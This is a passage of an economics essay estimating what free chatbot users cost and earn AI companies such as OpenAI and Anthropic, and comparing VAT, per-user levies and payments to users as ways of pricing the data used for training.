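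*Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on computing for free users in 2025, or 40% to 50% of its spending on running its models. If an average of 600 million people used ChatGPT free each week that year, each cost about $6.67 for the year, or 56 cents a month. The average is a rough guess, since weekly users more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026.

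*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, gives a lower cost estimate of $2.9 billion for 910 million non-paying users, but doesn't state the period. The number of users is slightly too high, because the same analysis counts only 905 million weekly users in total. Rolfes notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the cost.

OpenAI's accounts don't settle the matter. Citing audited documents, Zitron (2026) reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company spent $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue" and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counts some of the computing for free users as marketing, since the free tier is its main way of advertising its products. However, OpenAI recorded only $527 million of Microsoft's charges under sales and marketing, so most of the computing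 for free users must be in another category or have come from another supplier.

Advertising now covers a good part of the expense. By December 2026, ChatGPT's advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That was after the Cyber Monday sales; before the holidays, the rate was $2 billion. With a billion weekly users, these rates come to between 17 and 25 cents per user per month. The advertisements appear on the free and cheapest plans but not on the more expensive ones (*ChatGPT Shows Ads*).

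The value of future subscriptions is harder to estimate because OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many free users later subscribe. At the start of 2026, it predicted that its $8-a-month plan, which carries advertisements, would grow to 112 million users during the year while its $20 plan fell by 80% to 9 million (EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026)). If, for illustration, a free user has a 3% chance of spending a year on the $8 plan, she is worth $2.88 in future revenue, or 24 cents a month over the preceding year.

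On these rough figures, a is between 41 and 49 cents and c is 56 cents, so d would need to be only 7 to 15 cents a month for the free tier to pay for itself. That isn't an estimate of what the data is worth, because OpenAI could be running the free tier at a loss in the hope of larger advertising revenue later, and the cost figure is from 2025 while the advertising figure is from 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, earns nothing from advertising and has no plan to, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), so subscriptions, data and word of mouth have to justify the cost of its free users.

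VAT at 22% on 56 cents would be 12 cents, or between half and three quarters of what advertising brings in per user. The tax would be much higher if the authorities counted the cost of developing models. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, which is $2.46 a month for each of 650 million users. VAT on that would add another 54 cents, and the company would then owe more tax on a free user than it spends on computing for that user. *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?*, in Tom's Guide, points out that one more user barely raises the cost of developing a model. A tax that includes development costs could therefore lead a company to close a free tier even if its revenue covers the cost of serving its users.

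Outsiders would need to know four things to replace these guesses with real figures: the cost of each reply, the share of free users who later subscribe, the share who opt out of training, and how much the remaining users' data improves the models. Rolfes expects OpenAI to omit even its cost per token and revenue by segment from the document it must file before selling shares to the public.

### What companies do while data costs them nothing

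A company that pays nothing for data has reason to collect as much as it can. It therefore has reason to make training on user data the default, because in the example each user who never finds the opt-out setting is worth €1.00 a month more than one who refuses.

Companies also have a reason to keep chats for a long time, because chats are cheap to store and may help with models not yet designed. VAT would do little to change this, since a company that has already paid tax on the exchange saves no tax by deleting the data. A yearly charge on stored chats would give it a reason to delete those it no longer needs.

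Companies also design their products to collect feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) shows the forms that eBay, Anthropic, Google and Amazon use, and describes user feedback as cheaper to collect at scale than feedback from trained annotators, and possibly more representative. It attributes companies' underuse of this feedback to a lack of standards for collecting it. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes a more thorough system in the assistant NVInfo AI, which stores each question with its response and the user's reasons for liking or disliking that response, so that developers can improve particular parts of the assistant.

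Asking for ratings is harmless enough when it leads to better answers, but a rating also lets OpenAI train on that conversation even if the ChatGPT user has opted out of training. This gives OpenAI a reason to ask these users especially, though there is no sign that it singles them out.

Every reply costs money to compute, and a user's hundredth message in a month is probably less useful for training than her first, so a company that offers a free chatbot without advertisements has some reason to keep conversations short. Advertising weakens that reason. At the 6 cents per view that OpenAI charged in its pilot, and a computing cost of 0.4 cents per reply, one advertisement pays for 15 replies. A charge on training data would not reduce the incentive that advertising creates to prolong conversations, and might strengthen it if a company tried to recover the charge by showing more advertisements.

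Companies whose assistants remember users have another reason to encourage regular use. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that such an assistant gets better for each person as they use it, so they use it more and find it harder to leave.

Businesses that pay for AI services usually keep their data out of training, so developers depend heavily on consumers for data on how people use their products. This partly explains why developers accept the cost of serving free users, and why OpenAI and Anthropic have offered free tokens or discounts for business and developer data. Consumers ask for letters and recipes far more often than merger agreements, so a free tier is a poor source of data on the most profitable work.

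### Do more users lead to better models?

Competition authorities worry that data may protect the companies that already have it. A company with more users collects more data, builds a better product and attracts still more users. *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* (Ribera Martinez, 2026) lists such learning effects among the features of data that regulators think can make markets inefficient. *Contested Ground* (2025) argues that this feedback loop helped an earlier generation of internet platforms, and could make an incumbent hard to dislodge even when a competitor had a better product.

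The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have examined when this happens. An early version of their model, *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), contrasted learning from data with the traditional kind, in which a factory's costs fall with practice. Learning from data makes customers willing to pay more, and it can improve a product for an individual customer while she is still using it. The published version, *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), separates learning across users, where one person's data improves the product for others, from learning within one user, where it improves the product only for her.

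How long a company's data advantage lasts depends partly on how quickly the benefit of adding more data declines. Suppose each tenfold increase in useful chats adds 2 points to a model's score. A company with 100 million chats then leads one with 10 million by 2 points. If each gets 10 million more, the smaller company gains about 0.6 points and the larger one about 0.08. The smaller company gains about seven times as much from the same number of chats, so it should be willing to pay more for them, and its disadvantage shrinks as it adds data.

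Learning about one user works differently. If ChatGPT has learned about the tenant's flat, her landlord and how she likes her letters, a competitor with a better model still has to learn all this from scratch. Hagiu points out in lecture slides that switching gets harder the longer a user stays with a service. Users can make switching easier by taking their history with them, as Gemini's import tool allows.

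In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright warn against treating these effects as ordinary network effects. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, but more users make a chatbot more useful only if their data noticeably improves its answers. They consider many claims about lock-in exaggerated, and in *Is knowledge power?* they set out seven factors that determine whether the advantage lasts. In PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, the economist Taylor adds the condition that the company must use the data to improve the product. If it mainly uses the data to extract more from its users, they have less reason to come, and the cycle stops.

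Recent competition between AI companies fits the sceptics' view better. Rolfes reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in twelve months, although it started with far more users than anyone else. Over about 18 months, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 24% to 40%, while OpenAI's fell to 27%. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, calls the concern about data unjustified and overstated.

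These figures show that a large lead in users did not keep OpenAI from losing ground. Its users' data may still have mattered, because OpenAI might have lost more ground without it. Its main rivals also had billions of dollars, and Google had its own products used by billions of people, so their success is only weak evidence that a small company could do the same. User data probably matters most in products like Cursor's, where users' reactions feed into a new version within hours.

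### Would a charge hurt entrants more?

Nobody seems to have tested how a price on data would change what AI companies do. The effect would depend on each company's costs and revenue. Suppose an established company earns €1.60 per free user from advertising and later subscriptions, values each user's data at €0.60 and spends €1.60 serving each user. An entrant earns €0.70 per user, values the data at €1.50 because it has so little, and spends €2.00. VAT on costs would be €0.35 per user for the established company and €0.44 for the entrant.

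| Company | Surplus before VAT | Surplus after VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Established | €0.60 | €0.25 |
| Entrant | €0.20 | −€0.24 |

Under a data tax, an established company could keep its free tier, while a new entrant would need investors to cover the loss. The entrant would also have to pay for each new user's data, while the established company could keep using chats it collected before the tax began. Calculating the taxable amount requires detailed accounts, which cost nearly as much for a company with a million users as for one with a hundred million.

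An entrant with cheaper computing would fare better. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic can run its models at a third to a quarter of OpenAI's cost, and a tax based on costs would widen such an advantage. A legislature can also protect small companies with a threshold, as the New York bill of 2021 did by exempting the first million people. A threshold like this is easier to apply to a levy that counts users than to VAT, which applies the same rules to each supply once a business is in the system.

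### A tax, a levy or payments to users

To compare the policies fairly, suppose that each costs the company €0.44 a month for every free user who allows training. If the company changes nothing, it loses €0.24 per user under all three. The policies differ in what the company can do to avoid the cost and in who receives the money.

| Policy | Free access | Privacy | Use of substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
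| VAT on the exchange | At risk if the surplus is small and the terms are not uniform | Users gain if the company makes refusal free, and lose if it removes the choice | Little change while the data is worth more than the tax |
| Levy on each user who allows training | At risk, but the company can avoid the levy by not training | Better for users whose data is worth less than the levy | Replaces the least useful chats first |
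| Payment to each user who allows training | May become a paid service for people who refuse | More people may share sensitive data | Grows if many people refuse or cheat |

A levy on data used for training gives the company a reason to choose whose data it trains on. Suppose half its users supply data worth €0.20 a month and the other half €1.80, an average of €1.00. If the company can tell the two groups apart, it will stop training on the first group's data and pay the levy only for the second, which cuts the average levy from €0.24 to €0.12 per user. Half its users get more privacy, and the company loses only a tenth of the data's value. A levy charged for every user, whether or not the company trains on their data, would not have this effect.

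Paying users for data gives the company a reason to want less of it, but gives users a reason to offer more, including things they might have kept private. Some people would open several accounts or have a program write their chats. A company could limit this by paying in extra use of its service, which is worth little to someone who doesn't want it.

An AI company could also cancel out the payment by charging everyone €0.44 for access. Users who allowed training would get the €0.44 back, so the service would still be free to them, while those who refused would have to pay. This is the "pay or consent" arrangement that Meta tried in Europe. A law that requires payment for data would therefore also need to limit what companies may charge users who refuse.

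Any of these policies would make substitutes for users' chats more attractive, but paying people to write them would still be expensive. In the earlier example, a worker could write the most useful 3% of one user's yearly messages for $11.25, or about 94 cents a month. A charge of 44 cents on data that is otherwise free would not by itself make hiring the worker worthwhile. Developers would be more likely to turn to synthetic data and automatic checks, which can replace chats better for programming than for working out what a tenant wants to say to her landlord.

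*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) gives one reason to be careful about encouraging that shift. In its economic model, wider use of AI fills the pool of future training data with machine-written text, which lowers data quality and eventually makes AI less productive. Companies in a competitive market ignore the damage they do to the pool, so the government should tax AI. If a few companies dominate, they cut back too much on their own, and the government should subsidise AI instead.

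That model supports taxing the use of AI rather than what people write to it. A charge on users' chats could have the opposite effect, because it would make human data more expensive while leaving synthetic data untaxed.
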